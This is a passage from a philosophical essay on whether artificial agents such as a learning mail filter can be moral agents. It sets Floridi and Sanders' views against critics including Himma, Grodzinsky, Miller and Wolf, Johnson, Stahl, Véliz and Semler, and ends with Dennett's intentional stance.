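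1. If moral standards govern a being's behaviour, then that being has moral duties.
2. If it has moral duties, those standards should guide its behaviour, and people should evaluate its behaviour by them.
3. A being that is subject to moral standards in this way is accountable, or morally responsible, for its behaviour.

Himma treats "accountable" and "morally responsible" as equivalent in the last step, so for him a moral agent that cannot be responsible is a contradiction. He presents this as a relatively uncontroversial claim about the concept of moral agency and quotes philosophical encyclopaedias in support. Those quotations are weak evidence against Floridi and Sanders, who know that most philosophers use the concept differently and want to change it.

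The second step is a more serious problem for Floridi and Sanders because it requires guidance as well as evaluation. People can evaluate the mail filter by whether it keeps its errors below 2 percent. They can also evaluate a bread knife by its sharpness, but nobody thinks the knife has a duty to be sharp. Unlike a knife, the filter adjusts to its user's corrections, but not because it understands that losing a job offer is bad. Floridi and Sanders' threshold gives people a standard for judging the filter, whereas Himma means a standard that a moral agent can itself follow. He also argues that following such a standard requires consciousness, but that is a separate claim.

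Fritz, Brandt, Gimpel and Bayer argue that people should keep the terms "agent" and "moral agency" for humans. They want to do justice to both human responsibility and the moral significance of what computers do. Like Floridi and Sanders, they defend their choice of terms partly by what it helps people understand. But this rule would also exclude an intelligent alien who could explain and regret its actions, so the reason for the rule would have to be some capacity that humans have, not their species.

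Brey calls things like the filter "moral factors" instead of moral agents, meaning components of a network that have moral implications. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri similarly conclude that artificial agents can have a moral role without being moral agents in the strict sense. Brey's term avoids any suggestion that a program has duties, but it is very broad. A speed bump that makes drivers slow down near a school also has moral implications, though it doesn't learn or do anything unprompted. Floridi and Sanders' three tests distinguish the filter from the speed bump, which Brey's term does not.

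### Faultless responsibility

Floridi and Sanders' distinction leaves a practical gap when no one meant any harm. Suppose thousands of people discard advertisements from a recruitment agency, and a shared mail filter learns to delete everything the agency sends, including a job offer. None of them did anything wrong, but together they helped cause the loss. Floridi calls this kind of case distributed morality and, in an article on the subject, traces the concept to his 2004 work with Sanders.

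Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, asks who is responsible in such cases. He first explains why an ethics of intentions has trouble with them. Suppose that Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. It does not follow that they mean to cause *C*. If people can be responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for *C*, however bad it is.

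He therefore starts from whatever the actions affect. He imagines a simple system, like a vending machine, that moves between four states in response to inputs. One state is evil, two are neutral and one is good. An observer who sees only these states, and knows nothing about who supplied the inputs or why, can still tell whether the system is better or worse off. If it is worse off, Floridi proposes the following procedure:

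1. Identify the harmful action *C*.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible for *C*, unless there is a reason not to.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is satisfactory.

An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved in the interactions that led to *C*, but not by showing that it meant well. Floridi takes this idea partly from strict liability, which the law often applies to keepers of animals and makers of defective products.

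He takes the idea of passing responsibility back through a network from back propagation, a method of training neural networks. In the simplest version, a computer corrects each connection weight *w* by the rule

*w*(new) = *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *E* is the network's error, η is a small positive number that sets the size of the steps, and ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes. A weight that makes no difference to the error gets no correction, and one that makes a large difference gets a large one. Floridi's default is unlike this because it gives every agent in the network full responsibility, whether it contributed a lot or a little.

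Floridi gives two Dutch examples. The traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held each of three cyclists riding abreast fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. Another law allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede outside harbours. In a 1931 case where a fourth had joined them, the same court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the others to do anything about it.

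In both cases the court looked at how easily each party could have corrected the situation. The examples therefore support a more moderate principle than Floridi's default, which can make an agent responsible even if it could not have prevented the harm. He accepts that this would be unfair and calls such cases tragic. He also allows each agent's responsibility to be adjusted in proportion to its ability to avoid the outcome, which would bring his proposal closer to the Dutch rulings and back propagation.

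His other answer to the charge of unfairness is that the rule should be common knowledge in advance, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The cyclists would then have a reason to keep a third from joining them. He admits that people might become too cautious or stop taking part in useful activities, and suggests incentives to take reasonable risks. He also argues that people already use a cruder version of his method when they blame chief executives for mistakes the executives knew nothing about.

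This fills the gap for human beings by giving them a reason to prevent harms that none of them intends. But it replaces the earlier distinction between accountability and responsibility. In 2004 the filter was accountable as a source, and blaming it made no sense. In 2016 Floridi says that being the source of an outcome makes an agent morally answerable for it and open to praise or blame. He requires only that the agents be autonomous, interact and learn, the same three conditions as before, and he says some artificial agents meet them. Taken literally, this makes the filter responsible too.

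The deterrent would not work on a filter either, because a filter cannot know the rule, let alone know that others know it. Floridi could reply that people should adjust a network's programs and hold only its human members answerable. That would be sensible, but it would bring back the distinction between accountability and responsibility within the network. He leaves Wikipedia's bots, which made about 15 percent of all edits in 2014, for another article.

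### Once the words are fixed

Much of the disagreement disappears if "source" replaces "accountable" in Floridi and Sanders' sense, and "answerable" keeps its ordinary meaning. Both sides could then accept most of this table:

| | Source of good or evil | Passes the three tests | Can answer for what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a flood | yes | no | no |
| the mail filter | yes | yes, at the user's level | no |
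| a rescue dog | yes | yes | no |
| a two-year-old | yes | yes | barely |
| Oedipus | yes | yes | yes |

Floridi and Sanders count everything below the flood as a moral agent, while Himma would count only beings that can answer for what they do. Both sides can agree that the user should correct the filter and that resenting it would be silly.

Floridi and Sanders still disagree with Himma about whether moral standards can apply to something that cannot understand them. Suppose everybody who made, sold and used the filter took reasonable care, and it deleted the job offer anyway. Floridi and Sanders would say that the filter is an agent that did something evil, although nobody deserves blame. Himma would say that the filter did no wrong because it had no duty to deliver the message, and that the user's loss is a misfortune, as it would have been if lightning had destroyed the mail server.

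## The objection that designers stay responsible

The lost job offer is a mere misfortune only if everybody who made and sold the filter took reasonable care. Some critics suspect that Floridi and Sanders' view makes people too quick to assume that the makers and sellers did. These critics use levels of abstraction themselves, but they object that Floridi and Sanders stopped at a level that leaves out the makers.

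### Three kinds of table

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf ask whether a program that changes its own programming can become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They think Floridi and Sanders had not explored this question deeply.

They picture such a program as running on a table. For each state the program can be in and each input it can receive, the table gives the next state and the output. One entry in a mail filter's table might send any message containing the words "you have won" to the junk folder. Tables differ in how much of them the program can change:

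- If the table is unmodifiable, the program can only look up entries that somebody else put there.
- If it is modifiable, the program can change some entries. A filter might lower the score at which it rejects a message, by following instructions that it cannot alter.
- If it is fully modifiable, the program can change every entry, including those that govern how it makes changes.

Someone at the user's level sees what goes into the program and what comes out. Someone at the designer's level also sees the table.

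Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf call these levels LoA1 and LoA2, which can confuse readers of both articles because Floridi and Sanders had already used those labels for different levels in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. Their LoA1 is the coarse level at which a person and an earthquake look alike. Their LoA2 is the level of the hospital camera, which leaves out the code, whereas Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's LoA2 includes it.

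### When the table is fixed

At the user's level, a program with an unmodifiable table may be hard to tell from a person, but the difference is visible at the designer's level. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

A program that cannot change its rules can still look adaptable to a user, so Floridi and Sanders cannot deny that it is an agent at the user's level just because its rules are fixed. Suppose a filter remembers, for each of 20 senders, whether the user kept or threw away the last message. It needs one state for each combination, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and a designer could in principle supply a fixed table that covers them all. A user who threw away a newsletter would see the filter stop delivering it, and would conclude that the filter had learned. At that user's level, Floridi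 and Sanders have to count the filter as an agent, just as they count Menace as one until its rules can be seen.

The example helps the critics, because it shows that the user's level can hide whether somebody settled the program's behaviour in advance. But it also weakens the inference from a fixed table to full responsibility. The designer would generate the million entries with a short rule, not write them by hand, and would never think about most of the results. A designer can therefore fix what a program will do in every situation without foreseeing it, and blame usually depends on what a person could have foreseen.

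At the designer's level, we can see that somebody designed the filter, which separates it from a person regardless of how its table works. That is a good reason to ask what the designer did, but a weaker reason to deny that the filter is a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders' sense, because they never required an agent to have no designer.

### When the program can rewrite everything

For the sake of argument, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf then suppose that a program has a fully modifiable table, is capable of "learning*" and "intentionality*", and meets Floridi and Sanders' conditions for moral agency. The asterisks are best read as marking a program's counterparts of human learning and intention, so that the critics can discuss them without granting that programs learn or intend as people do. Roughly, a filter learns* when it rewrites its table in response to its experience with mail. It has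 intentionality* when its table directs it towards some result, such as an inbox free of advertisements, whether or not it understands or wants that result.

Even then, they argue, the designer retains strong moral responsibility. They call the responsibility "full" when the table is fixed, so "strong" leaves room for others to share it, such as the company that installed the program or the users who trained it. This second conclusion is compatible with the program being a moral agent, as long as its agency does not excuse the designer.

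The natural reason to hold the designer responsible is that they chose to build and release something that could rewrite itself. How much responsibility follows from that choice depends partly on what people knew at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who was experimenting with a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He released it on the internet, where it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were then so new that it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Programmers now know what worms do, so nobody would accept the same excuse today. Likewise, the first designer whose filter learned something harmful from its users had a better excuse than later designers would.

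### Tracing the rules back to people

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* supports Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf with a general procedure. The procedure is to identify who or what supplied a system's rules, then who or what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every such chain reaches a human outside the system after finitely many steps, the system is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains hold all the responsibility.

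The chain has one step for a mousetrap and two for a learning filter, because a programmer wrote the learning program that produced the filter's current rules. The paper applies the same reasoning to programs that evolve by selection and to programs that change how they adapt. In its examples, some part of the system that governs the changes stays as a programmer wrote it.

"Moral agent" here means something worthy of praise or blame, and Floridi and Sanders already accept that a filter is not one in this sense. They would resist the further claim that human beings always keep full responsibility. The paper uses a thought experiment to argue that responsibility does not shrink when a person builds a machine that builds another, and so on for a thousand generations. Suppose a company switches on a machine knowing that nobody can predict what it will build. The company is responsible for whatever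 comes out. Somebody then opens the casing and finds a thousand smaller machines inside, each of which built the next. It would be odd if this discovery made the company less responsible.

The reply is persuasive about the number of steps, but it assumes that the company was fully responsible to begin with. A company that runs an unpredictable machine is responsible for taking the risk. Whether it also deserves blame for a particular result depends on how serious the risk was and what precautions it took.

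The procedure also fails in the case that most interests Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf. If a program can rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting, it becomes a supplier of its own rules. One chain then loops without reaching a human being, so the procedure no longer assigns responsibility to anyone. The paper treats such a system as a distant prospect, but a few lines of code are enough to let a program overwrite its own updating instructions. A company should not be able to escape responsibility by adding those lines. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf avoid this result because they hold the designer responsible even when the whole table can change.

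### A status still under negotiation

Johnson and Miller think it is misleading to ask whether programs are really moral agents. They draw on the social study of technology, in which a new invention has "interpretive flexibility" as long as designers, buyers and others disagree about what it is and what it is for. The electronic synthesizer had this flexibility in the 1960s, when Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently built synthesizers with similar components. Moog gave his a keyboard, while Buchla preferred controls such as touch pads, which did not tie the player to the ordinary twelve-note scale. Moog's version won, and most people came to think of the synthesizer as a keyboard instrument.

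Johnson and Miller think that people are still struggling over what programs that behave independently will mean, and that choosing a level of abstraction is part of that struggle. For example, a level that records only incoming and sorted mail suits a company that would like its customers to blame the filter. Johnson and Miller accept that levels are useful for particular purposes, but they argue that taking a level out of its context can be dangerous if it obscures the people who make and run the system. When agency and responsibility are at stake, they want descriptions that keep a program connected to those people.

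Johnson had already argued that programs have no intentions of their own but carry those of their makers, which users activate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of automated tools for moderating online content. Developers often build these tools because their managers or clients want to keep certain material from users, and the design reflects what all these people think others should read. Someone who describes such a tool as an independent moral agent may never ask who wanted the material hidden. The description also doesn't settle who should repair the tool, make amends for the harm it does and take responsibility for the conditions under which it runs.

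Keith Miller, who co-wrote both of the 2008 critiques, later examined publicity that had this sort of effect, about an experiment in which a simulated robot tried to keep simulated humans from falling into a hole. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, grant that computers make decisions, in the sense of choosing between options. They argue that a decision is an ethical one only if it is part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise, and that it was misleading to suggest the robot was making ethical decisions. A reader who believed the publicity might ask why the robot let somebody fall, when it would be more useful to ask why its programmers gave it those rules.

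Johnson and Miller are right that people can negotiate over the phrase "moral agent". The facts observed at a given level of abstraction are less negotiable, since a filter either changes its sorting after corrections or does not. Floridi and Sanders also defend their wider use of the phrase partly by its benefits, which is already a kind of negotiation. Much therefore depends on the psychological question of whether people who call programs moral agents excuse the makers more readily. Johnson and Miller's worry that they do is plausible, while Allen guesses that the odd phrase puts people on their guard. An argument about meaning cannot establish either claim.

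### The reply from stewardship

Floridi and Sanders can answer that a program's accountability does not remove anyone's responsibility. An event can have several sources, and their definition does not require people to stop looking once they have found one. Floridi says it is "often perfectly appropriate" to hold only software engineers accountable. But he rejects the stronger view that one can always find a human who is accountable for what software does.

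He also gives makers a duty. He denies that his account makes the concept of responsibility redundant, and says it shows the need to understand better what the creators of artificial agents commit themselves to. He compares these creators to Plato's demiurge, the craftsman god who shapes the world. He holds them responsible for both what they create and its well-being, a duty he calls creative stewardship. The maker of a filter therefore remains responsible for it after releasing it.

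Stewardship is a good answer to the charge that the theory has no place for designers, but it fits poorly with one reason Floridi gives for dealing directly with a harmful program, which is that the idea of its "creator" may be neither appropriate nor well defined. If nobody can say who created a program, its steward can't be identified either. He could avoid this difficulty by assigning the duty to whoever now controls the program, as the law might require the present owner of an old dam to maintain it.

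The owner of a dam has a duty of care even though the dam is not an agent of any kind, and the makers of a filter would have the same duty even if Floridi and Sanders had never called it a moral agent. Stewardship therefore shows that their view is compatible with holding designers responsible, but not that it helps anyone do so better.

### A filter that blocks Welsh

Suppose a British email company runs one spam filter for all its customers, and the filter learns from what they mark as junk. Some organisations send newsletters in Welsh to people who cannot read it, and many of these people mark them as junk. After a few months, the filter blocks most Welsh email, including messages between relatives. Nobody at the company intended this, and nobody noticed it because the developers had tested the filter only in English.

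The filter works by comparing how often each word occurs in junk and in mail that customers keep. The Welsh word for "with" occurs in 300 of the last 100,000 junk messages and in 100 of the last 100,000 kept ones, so it is three times as common in junk. The filter treats every word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the ratios. If a letter contains ten common Welsh words with the same ratio, the filter multiplies the odds that it is junk by

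3¹⁰ = 59,049

A designer chose to have the filter treat words as independent, a common shortcut in such filters. As a result, the filter rates a letter that began at even odds as almost certain to be junk, even though the ten words together are hardly better evidence than one, because they show only that the letter is in Welsh.

The company might not see the problem in its overall figures. Suppose 1,000,000 messages arrive in a month, of which 5,000 are legitimate mail in Welsh. The filter wrongly blocks 4,000 of these and makes 8,000 other mistakes. Its error rate is 12,000 / 1,000,000 = 1.2 percent, so by Floridi and Sanders' definition it is a good agent if the tolerance is 2 percent. Somebody has to add an observable for language before the threshold function can register the 80 percent error rate for legitimate Welsh mail. Johnson and Miller warn that a level of abstraction can hide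 the makers of a system, and this one also hides the people whose mail the filter wrongly blocks.

Once the level of abstraction includes language, Floridi and Sanders would say that the filter is the source of an evil and accountable for it. They would have the company disconnect or retrain it without waiting to learn whether a person was at fault. That is sensible, because Welsh speakers need their mail back before an inquiry can finish. As stewards, the makers would also have to watch what the filter learned next.

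Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf would start with the filter's table, which is modifiable but not fully modifiable because the filter can change its word counts but not the rule for multiplying the ratios. If a designer is fully responsible when the table is fixed, and strongly responsible when the program can rewrite all of it, the designer can hardly be less than strongly responsible in between. They would want the filter's designers to explain why they used the shortcut and tested only in English, and then to change the rule.

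Changing the rule is a more lasting repair than restoring messages. If customers restored 100 of the 300 junk messages that contain the word for "with", the word would become about equally common in both kinds of mail, but only until other customers threw away the next batch of newsletters.

Johnson and Miller would also object if the company announced the fault by saying "Our filter has learned to reject Welsh", because this makes it sound as if the filter had developed a prejudice by itself. They would prefer the company to admit that it had released the filter without testing it on Welsh, because that tells Welsh speakers whom to complain to. The procedure in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* would assign responsibility to the company too, but also to the customers who marked the newsletters as junk, because they helped to supply the filter's rules.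 It leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them, and it would be harsh to give much of it to customers who only marked newsletters they could not read.

So far the two sides recommend different first steps, but the company could take all of them. The two sides conflict more sharply if the designers did everything anyone could reasonably ask. Suppose the designers tested the filter in Welsh and checked it every day, and one night it rewrote its own learning rule in a way no expert could have predicted. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf would still hold the designers strongly responsible, while Floridi and Sanders could say nobody was to blame. Floridi and Sanders have the better answer if "responsible" means deserving blame, but the critics are right if it means having to restore the mail, explain what happened and prevent a repeat. Floridi's idea of stewardship also leads to the conclusion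 that the designers have these duties.

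## The objection that moral agency needs a mind

Suppose lightning strikes a computer and, by coincidence, leaves a working copy of the mail filter on its disk. Nobody designed this copy, so the objection that designers stay responsible does not apply to it. Many philosophers would still deny that it is a moral agent, because it has no mind.

Critics of Floridi and Sanders disagree about what kind of mind a moral agent needs. Some require only intentional states, states such as beliefs and wishes that are about something. Others also require consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be the agent.

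### Data and what it means

Stahl gives the example of a man who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. Whether this is wrong depends on the rest of the situation. The man might be saving her from a reckless skater, she might have asked him to do it, or he might want a lorry to hit her. It could also matter whether a bird had startled him or drugs had impaired his judgement. Stahl argues that the list of such facts is endless, and that no algorithm can determine in advance which of them are relevant. People can tell which facts are relevant because they are in the situation and help to create its meaning by interacting with one another.

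He relies on a common definition of information as data with meaning. In his view, moral agents need information, but the computers of 2004 processed only data. The mail filter, for example, processes "offer" as a string of letters that appears in a certain share of junk mail, while its user knows what a job offer is and why a deadline makes it urgent.

Following Wittgenstein, Stahl holds that the meaning of a word lies in its use, so a computer could understand moral language only by taking part in moral conversation. But it would already need to understand the language to take part. Children get around this problem by growing up among people who speak to them. Stahl thinks a computer would have to go through something similar, with a body, emotions and the capacity to learn. Of these, Floridi and Sanders' adaptability test requires only the capacity to learn.

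Floridi and Sanders deny that an agent has to understand a situation to do good or evil in it. Stahl's example does not refute them, because it shows what people need to know to judge the push, not what the man needed to know to be its source. If he was sleepwalking, the bystanders would need to know that to judge the push, but he could be its source without knowing it. Stahl could reply that once the bystanders found out, they would stop regarding the push as something he did. This is plausible, but it assumes that actions come from states of mind, which needs its own argument.

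Stahl's reasoning applies better to the Moral Turing Test, in which a machine has to discuss morality. He thought a computer was unlikely to pass any time soon, but he did not rule it out in principle. Language models now discuss cases like his fluently, though they have never had a body or a childhood. Either a machine can learn some of the meaning in another way, or moral conversation takes less understanding than he thought.

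Stahl also accepts more of Floridi and Sanders' approach than his conclusion suggests. He agrees that how we ascribe responsibility depends on the level of abstraction, and he allows that there may be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they are not moral agents. Floridi and Sanders say almost the reverse, that computers can be moral agents without being responsible.

### What makes behaviour an action

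Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, explains the usual way of linking actions to states of mind, which goes back to David Hume. A reason for acting combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something, such as a desire. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has it. Moral reasons have the same structure, as when a donor thinks it good to increase people's pleasure and believes that a gift to charity will do so. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that all behaviour has causes, but only actions can also be explained by what the agent believed and wanted.

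Himma starts from this account of action in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*. He argues roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a being that performs acts, and acts are things that its intentional states cause it to do.
2. A moral agent is an agent that can also choose its acts freely and knows right from wrong.
3. These capacities presuppose consciousness.
4. Therefore nothing that lacks consciousness is a moral agent.

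Free choice requires at least that a being directly cause its own behaviour. Someone who flies into an uncontrollable rage because another person drugged him does not choose freely. This minimum requirement is close to what Floridi and Sanders call autonomy, and a filter that retrains itself overnight might meet it.

Knowledge of right and wrong is much harder for a filter to achieve. According to Himma, a moral agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles such as the one against harming innocent people. The agent must notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at another person's head. It must also apply the principle correctly in plain cases, such as by recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone. The filter can do none of this, even if its user trains it to deliver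 every job offer.

Floridi and Sanders deny the first two steps. They would beg the question if they replied that the filter passes their three tests, since Himma does not accept that passing them is enough for agency. But Himma would also beg the question if he relied only on what philosophers normally mean by "agent", because Floridi and Sanders propose a different meaning.

His starting point is also less secure than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the link between action and intention the standard conception, but notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency. Misselhorn counts a spider walking across a table as a simple case of action. These points support Floridi and Sanders' claim that the filter is an agent, but offer less support for calling it a moral agent. For Misselhorn, the kind of moral agency that machines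 might achieve involves acting from moral reasons, which nobody thinks the spider does.

The third step is the weakest. Himma admits that his conditions for moral agency do not mention consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to assume that they presuppose it. He argues that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame. This may show that blaming an unconscious machine is pointless, but Floridi and Sanders already agree that blaming a program makes no sense. His argument does not show that a machine would need consciousness to have the concept of murder or to recognise why the loaded gun matters.

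### Zombies that give to charity

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues more directly that moral agency requires consciousness. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep some promises and break others, all without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in a limited way, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail without feeling anything.

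Floridi had used zombies to support the opposite view, since he thought that a consequentialist would still count people as moral agents if they were zombies. Véliz grants that zombies could do good and harm, but points out that hurricanes do harm too. Her argument that zombies are not moral agents has these steps:

1. A moral agent can govern itself by moral reasons and answer to others for how it treats them.
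2. To respond to a moral reason, it has to understand why the reason matters.
3. To understand why hurting somebody matters, it has to know what pain feels like.
4. Zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore neither zombies nor algorithms are moral agents.

The third step does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping does not know what aching arms feel like. Véliz therefore thinks the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason to help. Following Hume, she holds that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, so a being without feelings would have no moral motive.

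Floridi and Sanders reject the first step. Part of Véliz's defence of it begs the question, because she writes that being a moral agent "just means that one is responsible for one's moral actions", which is what Floridi and Sanders deny. She also argues that tornadoes are autonomous in their sense, so such autonomy is irrelevant to moral agency. But Floridi and Sanders never said such autonomy was enough by itself, and a tornado does not learn.

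Véliz's practical argument is better. She says that people mainly want to identify moral agents so that they know who should answer when something goes wrong. A concept that includes algorithms serves that purpose poorly. But Floridi and Sanders want to find and correct sources of harm, and her argument does not show that this purpose is illegitimate.

Several of Véliz's examples are about programs that cannot change their goals. Some American for-profit colleges used algorithms to find customers for expensive degrees of little value, looking for people in the poorest postal areas who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Véliz says these programs could not resign or wonder whether it was right to prey on such people. But a moral zombie would resign whenever the person it copied would. Programs that cannot resign are inflexible, which is a different defect from being unable to feel.

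Testing whether moral agency requires feeling takes a zombie that behaves perfectly. Suppose it is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. Véliz doubts that the zombie responds to the woman's reason when it moves, since it has never felt pain. Yet it would also have moved if it had seen her wince, and it would have stayed if she had been acting in a play and wanted it there. It follows the reason as closely as a person would. The zombie does not care about her, but Véliz needs a further argument that caring is part of responding to a reason and not just a common cause of doing so.

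She questions whether machines could ever follow moral reasons so closely. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. Adding exceptions helps only in the cases somebody anticipated. The example gives a good reason to distrust simple rules, but this is an argument about reliability, and it would not apply to a zombie, which by definition handles new cases as well as a person does.

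Psychopaths can be intelligent and know what other people consider wrong, but they lack remorse and sympathy. Véliz agrees with philosophers who deny that they are full moral agents. Psychopaths do feel pain, so she says only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. The case supports requiring moral emotions, and it supports requiring sentience only because those emotions depend on it.

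### Moral understanding without feeling

James Moor, a philosopher of computing, distinguished explicit ethical agents from full ones. An explicit ethical agent picks out the morally relevant features of a situation and decides on that basis, so Misselhorn compares it to a chess program. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz argues that only a full ethical agent could be an explicit one.

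Jen Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz helped to supervise, disagrees. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and interacts with people but whose insides puzzle scientists. Some people would immediately call TJ a moral agent and others would refuse, so Semler looks for criteria to settle the matter and asks whether the answer should change if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms.

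Semler set out her criteria in the article *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*. The MINT Lab, a research group on machine intelligence and ethics, summarises them as four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that a being could have all four without consciousness, so she rejects the third step of both Himma's and Véliz's arguments.

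Semler still disagrees with Floridi and Sanders, because she thinks a moral agent needs a mind in the sense of having intentional states. She thinks an artificial system could be a moral agent in principle, but argues that the AI systems of early 2025, including large language models, were not even agents in the relevant sense. They lacked the mental states that intentional action requires, and fell far short of responding to moral reasons or understanding them.

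Like Floridi and Sanders, Semler separates doing wrong from being responsible for it. She uses "deontic moral agent" for a being whose actions can be morally wrong, and "responsible moral agent" for one that people can also hold responsible. But she thinks even a deontic moral agent has to be capable of intentional action. So on her view the mail filter did nothing wrong when it deleted the job offer, whereas Floridi and Sanders say it did evil.

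### A moral role

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri defend the standard account but do not regard artificial systems as neutral tools. A car that prompts its driver to fasten a seat belt helps to protect lives, and an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from lending makes loans fairer. Both systems have a moral role, but they are not moral agents in the strict sense because they have no beliefs or intentions of their own that explain what they do.

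Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri expect that Floridi might accuse his critics of assuming that only creatures with a human sort of psychology belong in morality, which is the assumption he set out to challenge. They reply that the requirement of a mind comes from an analysis of action, not from a preference for human beings. The standard account even excludes some humans, such as infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease.

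This answers the charge of prejudice, but Floridi and Sanders could accept the analysis and redefine a moral agent as anything that passes the three tests and whose behaviour can cause moral good or evil. The mail filter would still qualify, even if it never performed an action in the strict sense. The critics would then have to object to the word "agent" or show that the class is not worth picking out. The latter would be hard, since a user can correct a filter that learns but not a seat-belt alarm with a fixed rule.

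### Two concepts of a moral agent

Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" for a certain kind of source of good or evil, while most of their critics mean a being that can act for moral reasons. The two concepts are compatible. A filter that loses someone a job offer can be the source of that loss even though it cannot act for moral reasons.

To keep both, each side would have to concede something. Floridi says that once an agent's actions can cause good or evil, it is unclear what more it could need to count as playing the moral game. He would have to accept that the capacity to act for moral reasons is something more, and that it matters to some decisions. The critics would have to accept that some mindless things are a distinctive source of harm because they learn.

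They would also need two names. Floridi and Sanders already speak of morally responsible agents, but that term does not quite fit beings that act for moral reasons. A ten-year-old may share her lunch because another child is hungry, even though people do not yet hold her fully responsible for what she does. "Moral role" is too broad a name for what the filter picks out, since it also covers the seat-belt alarm.

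The choice of concept matters in practice when people decide what to hand over to machines. Suppose a hospital program allocates beds at least as fairly as the hospital's doctors do. By Floridi and Sanders' standard, the program is a good moral agent if it passes the three tests and its errors stay within the agreed tolerance. Semler argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. A patient who gets a bed may not care about the difference, but one who is refused may want the decision to have come from somebody who could understand why it mattered.

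## Dennett's intentional stance as a rival way to ascribe agency

Floridi left intentional states out of his account partly because he thought observers could not reliably detect them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought they could. On his view, observers can decide whether a thing has beliefs and desires by seeing whether assuming so lets them predict what it does, without looking inside it. An observer could therefore ascribe a simple kind of mind to a machine based on its behaviour, which is the same kind of evidence Floridi and Sanders use to show that the machine is an agent without a mind.

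### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. His usual example was a chess-playing computer. Suppose an enemy pawn attacks the computer's queen.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the reply from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which means following electric charge through a vast number of transistors. Lancaster University's course notes *The Intentional Stance* describe this task as prodigious but possible in principle.

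The design stance ignores what a machine is made of and relies on how it is meant to work. A chess program might look four moves ahead, count nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, and choose the move that leads to the best total. Anyone who knows this can predict its reply if the machine works as designed. If a chip overheats, only the physical stance will give the right answer.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a chess computer as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires that suit its situation. They assume that the computer wants to win and believes that a pawn can take its queen, so they predict that it will move the queen unless it has a better move. A beginner who knows nothing about programming can make this prediction in a second.

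The prediction is also riskier, because it assumes that the computer will do the sensible thing. If an opponent sets a trap that closes on the fifth move, a program that looks only four moves ahead will miss it and blunder. Someone who expects good chess won't foresee this blunder unless they also know the program's design.

Dennett applied the intentional stance even to thermostats. Bennett spells out such an explanation in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, in which a thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. This fits the facts, but a mechanical explanation is just as short: a metal strip bent as it cooled and closed the switch.

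### Stances and levels

Formalising the three stances as a gradient of three levels of abstraction is not as easy as Floridi says. The intentional stance needs observables for beliefs and desires, but it also assumes that the system acts rationally on them. In a gradient, the coarser description must allow whatever the finer one allows. The chess program's design allows it to fall into the trap, but the assumption that it plays well does not, so the two descriptions conflict. Reconciling them would require adjusting the beliefs ascribed to the program, perhaps by saying it believed that nothing dangerous lay beyond the fourth move.

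Floridi and Sanders ascribe properties of how a system changes, whereas Dennett would ascribe particular beliefs and desires. On Floridi and Sanders' account, the mail filter responds to its surroundings, does some things unprompted and alters its own rules, but nobody can predict from this which message it will delete next. Dennett would predict that it will delete a recruitment agency's next message by assuming that it wants to keep junk out of the inbox and believes that the agency sends junk. His approach does not require learning, so a chess program with fixed rules is an intentional system even though it fails Floridi and Sanders' adaptability test.

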